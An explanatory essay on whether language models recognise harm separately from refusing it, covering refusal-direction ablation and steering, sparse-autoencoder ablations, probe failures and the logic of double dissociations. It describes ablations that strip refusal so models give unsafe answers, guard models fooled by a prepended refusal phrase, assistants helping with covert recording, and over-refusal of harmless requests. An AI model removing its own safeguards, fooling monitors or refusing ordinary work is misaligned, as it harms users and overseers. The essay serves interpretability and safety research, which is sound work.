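# Can harm recognition and refusal be shown to be separate mechanisms in language models?

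## How harm recognition and refusal are studied inside a language model

Developers train chat models, the language models behind AI assistants, to turn down requests that would cause harm. This seems to require both harm recognition and refusal. Harm recognition means that the model internally registers a request as harmful, whatever it does next. Refusal means that the model declines to carry out a request. Researchers disagree about whether the two have separate mechanisms or share one. If they are separate, a model that someone has tricked out of refusing may still contain an internal signal of harm that a monitor could detect. If they share one, the signal disappears along with the refusals.

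Harm recognition and refusal can each occur without the other, as two models' responses to the same request show. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that take in first-person video, as smart glasses do, and one test request concerned secretly recording another person. Google's Gemini 3 Flash suggested places to hide the camera, although it correctly identified the intent, the person affected and the loss of privacy when asked about them. Baichuan-Omni-1.5, an open-source model, briefly refused the request but judged it harmless when questioned.

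Pooled over nine models, the assistants refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of those they did not. Understanding made refusal more likely, but the models still answered about half of the requests they understood. It made almost no difference for Baichuan, which refused about 36% of the requests it understood and 33% of those it did not, based on the shares that Han and colleagues report.

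Other tests show the same gap. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, gave computer-use agents office tasks in which no single screen looked dangerous. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session, but one page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C and another says the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose open-weight and flagship agents completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the hazard in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. The agents flagged the problem when asked about the same pages. Proprietary models did much better, at or below 3.6%, though some achieved this partly by leaving harmless work undone. The size of the gap also depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that models identified a harm as wrong and gave guidance anyway in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance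 cases. The opposite failure, refusing a harmless request, is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates it with "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that shares its wording with a violent one.

When a model answers a harmful request, its behavior alone cannot show whether it recognized the harm. Researchers can ask the model whether the request is harmful, but the model then processes a new prompt. It may recognize a harm that it missed while answering the original request, or it may have recognized the harm while answering and still get the question wrong. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation as it answers the original request.

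### The parts of the model that matter here

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes a reply by producing one token after another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual design in terms of a residual stream. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place:

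new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, and its value at any layer is an activation. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions through many attention heads, each of which reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, weights them, and writes a result into the current one. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

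Because attention runs only backward, the activation at each position can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token of a request is therefore the earliest position where the activation can reflect the whole request.

Chat models receive every message inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template places a few tokens between the request and the reply, which gives researchers two positions to compare: the last token of the request and the last token before the reply. The model has read the full request by both positions, so any difference between them must come from the template tokens and what the model has computed in the meantime. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and concluded that harmfulness is encoded at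 the earlier position and refusal at the later one. They focused on the template because they had found that deleting the marker that closes the user's turn could make a model stop refusing a prompt it had refused before.

### Directions and probes

An activation with thousands of coordinates is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties of the input seem to vary along lines in that space, called directions. Researchers commonly find a direction by taking a difference of means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set's activations at one layer and position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the harmful requests averaged (5, 1) while the harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (4, 0). Scaled to length 1, it becomes the unit vector r = (1,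 0).

The score of an activation h along r is the dot product h·r. For example, if r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. If harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low, the score can serve as a simple detector of harmful requests.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels to test whether a property can be read from them. Running a probe at every layer shows where the property can be read. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a probe for the input language in a multilingual model was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, only 40% at layer 11, and 96% again by layer 18. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The middle layers had apparently removed much of the difference between languages.

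A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but it does not show that later components use it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests presence and use separately with the same harmfulness direction. The score along the direction measures whether harm is decodable, and adding or removing the direction tests whether it changes refusal.

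### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation is the removal of a component or direction from the model's computation, the counterpart of a brain lesion. For a unit vector r, the definition of removal is a projection:

h' = h − (h·r)r

For the same h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the score h·r is 3, so the part of h along r is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). Removing it gives h' = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). The new score along r is zero, as it would be for every other activation, so harmful and harmless requests no longer differ along r. The second coordinate is still 4.

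Ablating r can also change scores along other directions that are not at right angles to r, which matters for arguments about separate mechanisms. Let s = (0.6, 0.8) be another unit vector, standing for some other property. Before the ablation, the score of h along s is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Afterward it is 0 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, because s has a component along r and the projection removed that part of the score. Scores along directions at right angles to r stay the same at the point of ablation, but they may change in later layers, which compute with the altered vector.

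Researchers also ablate model components. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set varying shares of the weights in attention and feed-forward blocks to zero and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the language impairments that brain damage can cause. They caution that zeroing weights can create internal states unlike any that arose in training, so they treat the symptoms as stress-test results rather than a direct measure of what the missing weights normally do.

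Steering adds a multiple of a direction r to an activation h, giving h' = h + αr, where the number α sets the strength. With r = (1, 0) and α = 2, the activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce a behavior, while ablation, which removes the direction, tests whether the behavior depends on it.

Patching replaces activations from one run with those from another to see which outputs change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, the term used in the theory of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation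 at one layer and one position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to account for the difference between the two answers in this context. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

For refusal, the pair would be a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one. A researcher can also limit the swap to a single direction, r. If the activation is (3, 4) in the harmful run and (1, 2) in the harmless run, and r = (1, 0), patching only along r gives (3, 2). This takes the value along r from the harmful run and the rest from the harmless run. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) relies on restricted swaps of this kind. Patching is somewhat less disruptive than ablation because the model produced each patched value on a real input, although a mixture like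 (3, 2) may still be a combination that no input would produce.

### The single-direction finding

The present debate goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, at the template positions after the request, and selected one direction by its effect on refusal. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

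With the direction removed, the largest model from each family stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its original score on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On a fourth test, of truthfulness, scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. So refusal depends on this direction in a way that general ability does not. But none of the four tests was built to check whether a model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so these results don't show whether harm recognition is separate from refusal.

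The way the direction was found also doesn't show whether it represents harm or refusal. Suppose harm shifts the average activation by a vector a, being about to refuse shifts it by a vector b, and the shifts add. If the model refuses the harmful requests in the sample and answers the harmless ones, the difference between the mean activations for the two groups is a + b, and more data of the same kind can't separate a from b. Selecting the direction for its effect on refusal guarantees that it affects refusal, but a harm signal that refusal depends on would pass the same selection.

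One published example illustrates the ambiguity. With the direction added, a model asked for three health benefits of yoga refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The text of the reply is consistent with two explanations. The intervention may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, which then led it to refuse. Or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then supplied the kind of reason that usually accompanies refusals in its training data.

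Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" as a functional description and conceded that the directions "could represent other concepts such as 'harm' or 'danger'". They also noted that appending a nonsense string to a harmful request strongly suppressed their direction in one model, whereas earlier work had reported that such strings barely altered the representation of harmfulness. This discrepancy hints at separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, though the studies had built their directions differently.

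Later work has qualified the 2024 finding that refusal depends on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including those based on safety policy and lack of capability, and reports a distinct direction for each. However, steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The 2024 finding still holds as a claim that refusal depends on a direction, but it does not show whether that direction represents harm, refusal or both.

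### Why turn to neuropsychology

The obvious next experiment is to disable refusal and see whether harm recognition survives. Neuropsychologists have reasoned this way for more than a century, inferring how the normal mind is organized from what patients lose and keep after brain damage. They study patients because abilities that may be distinct mostly work together in a healthy person, which makes them hard to tell apart by observation. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* makes this point about JB, a patient with a selective deficit of verbal short-term memory, whose case revealed a separation of functions that "would have been hard to draw by studying normal subjects only". A chat model that behaves as its developers intended poses the same difficulty, because it refuses what it recognizes as harmful and answers the rest.

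One large advantage of experimenting on models rather than stroke patients is that researchers can choose what to damage, then discard that copy and damage a fresh one somewhere else. A stroke damages whatever tissue it reaches, and nobody can undo it. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network with perfect precision. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) also lists exact, reproducible removal as an advantage over lesions in people.

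Even when researchers disable a precise part of a model, they still need an argument to infer the structure of the intact system from the abilities that survive. Neuropsychologists have developed this argument in detail, especially for the double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs the first ability but spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. They have disputed its assumptions just as thoroughly. Roll and colleagues observe that researchers who study brain damage and those who study the insides of language models have so far worked largely separately.

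## What a double dissociation is and what it is meant to prove

Two patients with memory disorders illustrate the argument from brain damage. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a patient known as HM, who could no longer commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. But his short-term memory was intact, and he could still repeat six digits in order. When damage impairs one ability but spares another, the pattern is called a single dissociation.

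HM's case alone did not show that the two kinds of memory were separate. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, information passed through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. Long-term memory therefore depended on everything short-term memory did, plus some further process, and HM could have lost only that further process. The theory also implied that nobody could lose short-term memory and still form long-term memories normally. But Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then described KF, a patient with a severe head injury who could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally.

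HM and KF together form a double dissociation because each lost the ability the other kept. Their cases shifted support toward theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that digit tests measure.

A single dissociation is weaker evidence of separate systems than a double dissociation because one task may be easier than the other, as *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This isn't good evidence of separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read. Shallice called this a resource artifact, a dissociation that arises because one task needs more of a shared resource. A second patient with the reverse pattern makes that explanation much harder to defend.

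### Teuber's definition and the later one

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea of a double dissociation to the French physician Bouillaud in 1825, but credits the first clear working definition to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955. Teuber knew that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. He wanted to know whether that ability depended on the temporal lobes alone, and whether the temporal lobes served any other ability.

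Even if patients with this damage could still tell things apart by touch, that would not have shown that visual and touch discrimination depend on different areas of the brain. Both might depend on the same area, with vision more easily impaired by damage there. Teuber therefore also required a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had lost touch discrimination but kept visual discrimination. The different location was part of his definition, and the conclusion was about areas of the brain.

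Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged as a research program in the 1960s, kept the crossed pattern of abilities but dropped the condition about location. Its conclusions are about the components of the mind, wherever they are in the brain. Two components could be functionally distinct and still share the same tissue. Almost any injury would then damage both, and no double dissociation would ever appear.

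Researchers who ablate parts of a language model always know what they removed, so they can usually meet Teuber's stricter condition. But an experiment may show that refusal and harm recognition depend on different sets of internal features without showing that either set is a module, meaning a component that does one job and can be damaged or changed without altering how other components work.

### How large the difference has to be

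Shallice graded dissociations by strength. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs one task within the normal range and the other well below it. In a strong dissociation, the patient is below normal on both tasks but much worse on one. In a trend dissociation, the patient does worse on one task than the other, but the difference is too small to count as strong.

In practice, researchers compare the patient with healthy people twice. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, a study of a patient with a Huntington's-like disease, first checks whether each of the patient's two test scores is below the normal range, then whether the gap between them is unusual compared with the gaps among healthy people. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the second check is logically necessary. In its simulations,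 dropping the first made real dissociations easier to detect.

Even two classical dissociations may not be enough to prove separate systems. Shallice showed that mild damage in one patient and severe damage in another can sometimes produce opposite patterns from a single system. To rule this out, each patient must also do significantly better than the other on one of the two tasks.

Bates and colleagues warn that if a test is unreliable, a crossover may vanish when the same patients take it again, even if the original averages looked convincing. They also warn that the size of a gap between two scores means little without knowing how closely the scores normally correlate. If scores on two tasks almost always match, a patient with two fairly ordinary but different scores can be rarer than one with two extreme scores. They tested definitions of dissociation on two large groups of patients in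 Rome, using pairs of measures with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. Methods that ignored the correlation could miss many dissociated patients, especially where the correlation was high.

Ablation experiments have a simpler baseline than patient studies. Neuropsychologists rarely have a patient's scores from before the injury, so they estimate what was normal from other people's scores. Researchers can compare an ablated model with the original on the same prompts. This comparison is still subject to sampling error, because a different set of prompts could give a different result.

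### The argument from damage to separate mechanisms

The inference from a double dissociation to separate mechanisms needs at least five premises, and each has its own critics.

1. The tasks measure the intended abilities. Critics attack this premise when a score could have changed for another reason, such as an unreliable test or a scoring method that mistakes a change of wording for a change of behavior.
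2. The damage is local: it removes one part and leaves the rest working as before. The objection is that the parts of a densely connected system may depend on one another, so that losing one disturbs the others.
3. The undamaged parts do not reorganize. Critics point out that a brain may develop new ways of working in the months after an injury, in which case the patient's abilities no longer reflect the original system minus a part.
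4. The cases shared one architecture beforehand. If people differ in how their minds are organized, two patients' deficits may come from two different systems and can't be combined into a picture of one.
5. No single-mechanism account fits the results as well. Resource artifacts are an objection to this premise, as is any other way for one system to produce the crossed pattern.

If all five hold, the best account of the intact system has at least partly separate mechanisms for the two abilities.

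Davies reports that the psychologist Max Coltheart covers the second and third premises with one assumption, subtractivity, which says that damage can remove components but can't add new ones. Patients can still compensate under this assumption, because someone who has lost the usual way of doing a task may manage it by using intact components differently.

Compensation can nevertheless produce a misleading double dissociation. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines inferring how the body works from two tasks, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, both normally done standing up and with the right hand. An injured right hand ruins the writing but leaves the person able to pick fruit with the left, while injured legs ruin the fruit picking but leave the person able to write sitting down. The tasks dissociate in both directions although they normally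 use the same parts of the body. The damage was local and nothing reorganized, so the example counts against the fifth premise rather than the second or third.

Some premises are easier to defend when the subject is an ablated model. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it can't relearn a lost ability, although its later layers do compute with altered input. If both ablations use copies of the same trained model, both cases had the same architecture beforehand, though other models may not share it.

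Davies also lists modularity, the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, among the working assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that this assumption has drawn extensive criticism. A researcher who accepts it can study patients to find out which components exist. But someone asking whether harm recognition and refusal are separate in a language model can't start by assuming that the model divides into separate parts, because that is close to what they are trying to find out. They therefore have to rely mostly on the comparison with single-mechanism accounts.

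### Deduction or inference to the best explanation

If the argument is a deduction, meaning that a double dissociation guarantees separate mechanisms, one counterexample refutes it. Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. It would be wrong to conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems, because almost all of the machinery is shared and only some small chemical step differs. Two abilities could likewise share nearly everything, and damage to the small part they don't share would still produce an arbitrarily sharp double dissociation.

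Shallice gave an example that lacks even these small separate parts. One patient may have a blind spot 9 degrees from the center of vision and another may have one at 15 degrees. Each sees normally where the other is blind, but both spots are part of one continuous map of the visual field.

Davies argues that the case for separate mechanisms from a double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation, a view Davies had earlier defended with Coltheart in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Coltheart and Davies, 2003). A theory of separate mechanisms gains support if it explains the results better than its rivals do, and it can lose that support when someone thinks of a better rival. Some neuropsychologists did write as if the inference were conclusive, including Teuber, who called a double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". But Davies argues that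 the field never really depended on a special rule of deduction, so critics who refute such a rule have refuted very little.

Probabilities make this reading more exact. Let T2 be the theory that two tasks have separate systems, T1 the theory that they share one, and DD the finding of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

odds on T2 after DD = likelihood ratio × odds on T2 before DD

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a double dissociation (DD) if the systems are separate (T2), divided by its probability if there is one shared system (T1). It measures how far the finding shifts the odds of T2 relative to T1, and a ratio above 1 shifts them toward T2.

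Davies imagines a brain with only two locations. If one system does both tasks, the probability of a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that each has its own location. In that case, the probability is 0.1 when the two patients have damage in different locations and zero when they have damage in the same one. If the two systems are instead spread over the whole brain, the probability is still 0.001.

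If nobody knows where the patients' damage is, and it is equally likely to be in the same place or in different places, separately located systems give a probability of 0.05, halfway between 0.1 and zero. Averaging this with the 0.001 for spread-out systems gives 0.0255, so the likelihood ratio is 0.0255 / 0.001 = 25.5. If the damage is known to be in different places, the average becomes (0.1 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.0505 and the ratio rises to 50.5. Meeting Teuber's condition about location therefore strengthens the evidence even for a theory purely about the mind.

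The added support depends on the two systems having the same locations in both patients. If they are as likely to have swapped places as not, the ratio falls back to 25.5. Copies of one language model avoid this problem because each component is in the same place in every copy.

A large likelihood ratio may not settle the question. If the odds of separate systems started at 1 to 100, a ratio of 25.5 would raise them only to about 1 to 4. The real probabilities are also hard to know. In an experiment Davies discusses, Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to produce English plurals and past tenses, then removed a random 1% of the connections from each of 13,720 copies. On their strictest criterion, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one lost regular verbs and kept irregular ones. Davies uses these counts to estimate that the probability of a double dissociation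 is about 1.3 in a million if there is only one route. Calculating the likelihood ratio would also require doing the same damage to a network with two routes.

The experiment also shows why the number of attempts matters. Any given pair of copies was very unlikely to show a double dissociation, but Plunkett and Bandelow found one because they had thousands of copies to choose from. A researcher who tries many ablations on a model and reports the two most striking would also have many chances to find an improbable result.

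If the argument is an inference to the best explanation, there is also no sharp distinction between single and double dissociations. Chater notes that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. KF's memory loss was evidence of this kind because the leading theory of memory had ruled it out.

Chater's objections also apply to brain imaging, because two tasks that activate different areas may still rely on mostly the same mechanisms. Machery (2012) argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* that inferences from dissociations are nonetheless better justified than cognitive neuroscience's inferences from function to structure. A similar contrast holds in language models between ablation and probes, which resemble brain imaging.

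### Which architectures deficit patterns can tell apart

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked which architectures a researcher could tell apart after seeing every pattern of deficits that damage can produce, rather than whether double dissociations are good evidence.

Glymour represents an architecture as a diagram of components joined by one-way connections, with inputs at one end and behavior at the other. A capacity is a pairing of inputs with an output, such as seeing a written word and saying it aloud. Damage deletes components or connections, and a capacity fails if the damage breaks any pathway it normally uses. Glymour assumes that everyone has the same diagram before damage, and that every possible kind of damage eventually appears in some patient. A method for inferring the diagram succeeds if it eventually gives the right one and never changes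 its answer after that, even if the researcher can't tell when this has happened.

In Glymour's main example, two inputs and two outputs give four capacities, one for each pairing of an input with an output. In one candidate diagram, each capacity has its own pathway, so patients can show any combination of losses. In another, all four pass through one central component. A patient then can't lose exactly one capacity, because damage to an input or an output removes two and damage to the center removes all four. Four more diagrams each allow one particular capacity to fail alone. The researcher can identify the right diagram by always choosing one that permits every pattern seen so far and as few others as possible. One patient who has lost exactly one capacity would rule out the diagram with just the central component.

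But some diagrams produce the same patterns of deficits, so studying more patients cannot distinguish them. If two capacities end in the same output, one can add a component that both pathways pass through just before that output. Damage to the new component removes both capacities, just as damage to the output already did. One can also replace any component with a network that connects all its inputs to all its outputs. Patterns of deficits cannot reveal this additional structure.

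Patients' deficits reveal much less about the structure if components can be partly damaged. Suppose weak damage to the central component removes only the most demanding of the four capacities. A capacity can then fail alone in that diagram too, so the deficits no longer distinguish it from diagrams they could previously rule out. Glymour concludes that identifying the structure is then hopeless without strong prior knowledge of how demanding each capacity is for each component.

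Under these conditions, Glymour still allows us to infer from a double dissociation that ability A involves one component and ability B involves a different one. But either ability may also need the other's component. A double dissociation between harm recognition and refusal would therefore be compatible with both abilities using both components to different degrees.

### A double dissociation between two kinds of refusal

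Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report a result that looks like a textbook double dissociation. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google. It refused all of their harmful requests and all of their questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions, but none of their ordinary factual questions.

Khindkar and Povarova damaged the model selectively using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features. This one had about 16,000 features, with about 91 active at a time. At layer 20 of the model's 42, they ranked the features by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on ordinary questions, and set the top 250 to zero. They then did the same with the features that were more active on questions about the model. Removing random features left refusal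 unchanged.

The refusal rates below come from a program that searched the replies for refusal phrases. GPT-4o mini also rated how far each reply complied with the request, from 0 to 5. The table gives the average change in that rating, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Change in compliance, harmful requests | Change in compliance, questions about the model |
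|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Harmful-request features | 55% | 100% | +0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) | +0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.15) | +0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55) |

The refusal rates form a double dissociation and cross over as Shallice required. Each ablation mostly affects its own kind of request. Each cell has only 10 to 20 prompts. With 20 prompts, rates of 55%, 95% and 35% would correspond to 11, 19 and 7 refusals, and the gap between 100% and 95% would be one prompt. The two large drops are too big for one or two unusual prompts to explain, but their exact size is uncertain.

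On the compliance ratings, the experiment shows a single dissociation rather than a double one. Removing the harmful-request features made the model more compliant with harmful requests, but removing the self-reference features had no effect distinguishable from zero on the ratings for questions about the model.

The two measures disagree because the second ablation mostly changed how the model declined. GPT-4o mini also sorted the replies by type. Before the ablation, it classed 65% of replies to questions about the model as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which change the subject or the framing without openly refusing. Afterward, it classed 40% as refusals, 50% as deflections and 10% as neither. The model still avoided the question 90% of the time, but the phrase-matching program counted only 35% of replies as refusals. Khindkar and Povarova say that program also counts deflections,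 but it evidently missed many of the ones the ablated model produced.

This casts doubt on the premise that the tasks measure the intended abilities. If refusal means declining to carry out a request, the drop to 35% greatly overstates the loss. The compliance rating may understate it, because a model asked to print its hidden instructions may have none to print, and so could score low on compliance even if it no longer declined.

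Even if both effects were secure, they would separate two kinds of refusal rather than harm recognition from refusal. Both columns of refusal rates measure only whether the model declines, not whether it still recognizes a request as harmful. Khindkar and Povarova selected the harmful-request features by comparing requests that the model refused with questions that it answered, so the features could belong to harm recognition, to refusal or to both. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction has the same ambiguity. Khindkar and Povarova think the harmful-request direction carries information about both the type of request and the wording of the refusal.

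Two architectures could have produced the table. In one, the model has two refusal circuits, one for harmful requests and one for questions about itself. In the other, it has two detectors that feed a single refusal mechanism. The table can't show which is correct, because both pathways end in refusal and, by Glymour's result, adding the shared mechanism doesn't change which deficits are possible.

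To choose between the two, Khindkar and Povarova use the location of the damage, which Glymour's patterns leave out. They repeated the ablations at layers 9, 20 and 31. Removing the harmful-request features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Removing the self-reference features raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 at the same layers. They conclude that the different profiles favor two circuits.

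The evidence does not support that conclusion well. Two detectors operating at different depths could produce the difference even if a single refusal mechanism followed both. For example, recognizing a question about the model may take less processing than recognizing a harmful request. The effects in the self-reference profile are also small, and the one at layer 20 is not distinguishable from zero.

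The result at layer 31 points, if anything, toward a shared mechanism. Removing the harmful-request features there also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.35. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that this layer handles the wording of refusals rather than the content of requests. Many of its top features concern apologies and warnings, whereas those at layer 9 concern things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. The theory of two detectors predicts a late stage that serves both kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova also report that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which studied the same model, found a core of features shared across categories of refusal alongside more specific ones.

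Another of their experiments fits both architectures. When the model was answering questions about itself, they added the difference between its mean activations on harmful and ordinary requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its wording changed. Terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" and stock phrases such as "I cannot provide" rose from a combined 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding random directions gave 1.13 to 2.16. The added direction may have activated a separate circuit with its own vocabulary. Or it may have marked the request as harmful in the input to a shared mechanism, which then produced refusals that cited harm.

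A more direct test would be to search for a late component whose removal stops both kinds of refusal and leaves ordinary answers intact. Finding one would favor a shared mechanism, and finding none after a thorough search would favor two circuits. Khindkar and Povarova sampled only three of the 42 layers and separately chose which features to remove for each kind of request, so their experiment was not designed to find such a component.

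## What counts as recognizing harm and what counts as refusing

Khindkar and Povarova's two measures of refusal disagreed, and neither measured harm recognition. Testing whether an ablation separates harm recognition from refusal requires a measure of each. Every measure now in use can shift when the ability it is meant to measure has not changed, or stay the same when that ability has changed.

### Measures of recognition

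Researchers usually measure recognition by how accurately a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the probe stays accurate after an ablation, that suggests the model still recognizes harm. But the probe may be relying on wording, since a probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, and harmful and harmless requests usually differ in wording as well as in harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on last-layer activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from their training datasets. On harmful requests from two other datasets, accuracy was below 50% in every case and zero in the worst. A classifier that counted words and short word sequences, with no access to the model, usually scored above 95% on the original datasets.

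Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with violent vocabulary, such as the one about killing a Python process.

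These failures concern what the probes learned. A model could still have a stable signal of harmfulness that a probe does not use because phrasing separates the training sets more easily. In an ablation study, such a probe may stay accurate after the ablation has destroyed recognition, as long as the phrasing of the request can still be decoded. Testing the probe on harmful and harmless requests with matched grammar and vocabulary removes much of this risk.

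Even a probe that does read harmfulness shows only that the activations contain that information. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the first is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. If the component that triggers refusal uses only the second coordinate, a probe on the first would classify every request correctly, but lowering the first coordinate would not prevent any refusals.

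Something similar may happen in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the model complied with probability 0.77 when it comprehended a request's moral content and 0.73 when it did not.

Harm recognition, as defined here, should involve a signal that affects something the model does, though it need not affect refusal. If nothing the model does depends on the signal, it's hard to say that the model has registered the harm rather than that the researcher has extracted it.

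Asking the model whether a request is harmful avoids this problem because the answer is part of the model's behavior. However, the question is a new prompt, as noted earlier, and an intervention can change how likely the model is to give a particular answer for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, an ablation that only made the model unlikely to say "yes" would look like a loss of recognition.

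Researchers could also look for a shift in how the model reads an ambiguous request. "How do I shoot a wedding?" is normally about photography, but a model that took it to be harmful would probably read it as about guns. But the reply is usually the only evidence of how the model read the request, and a refusal may mention danger whatever caused it, as in the yoga example.

A task that shows how the model interprets a request without prompting it to refuse would be more informative. For example, to translate the wedding question into French, the model has to choose between a verb for taking photographs and one for firing a gun. This only works for requests with two meanings, so it can't measure whether a model recognizes an openly harmful request.

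### Measures of refusal

The easiest way to measure refusal is to search replies for phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". *COSMIC* (2025), which proposes a different way to select refusal directions, argues that phrase matching misses refusals worded differently. Compliance counts can also be wrong. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's ablations of OLMo-3, all 17 replies counted as newly compliant began "Certainly, however" and then redirected the user.

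A judge model that rates how far a reply complies should be less sensitive to wording, but it can also be misled. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested guard models, which are classifiers that label requests or replies as harmful or safe. Adding a refusal phrase to the start of a reply could change a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. In many of these cases the guard did not relabel the reply as a refusal, so only its verdict on harm changed.

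This matters for steering experiments because an intervention might make a model apologize and then answer anyway, which could improve the judge's rating without reducing the help the user gets. Compliance ratings also can't distinguish a model that declines from one that tries and fails, which is a risk whenever an ablation damages general competence.

Researchers can also measure refusal by an activation's score along a refusal direction instead of by the model's reply, but that score is only a correlate of refusal. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments for complying into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model then complied with 6 of 10 requests it had been refusing, and its score along the refusal direction moved toward compliance. But scores moved at least as far along about one in five random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations,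 so the change in the score was not specific to refusal.

A low score can also be uninformative. A companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), used a test that measures how much of a direction lies within a set of directions for moral content. At a template token just before OLMo-3's reply, directions known to carry moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). The test missed moral content that was known to be there, so a low score for another direction would not show that it lacks moral content.

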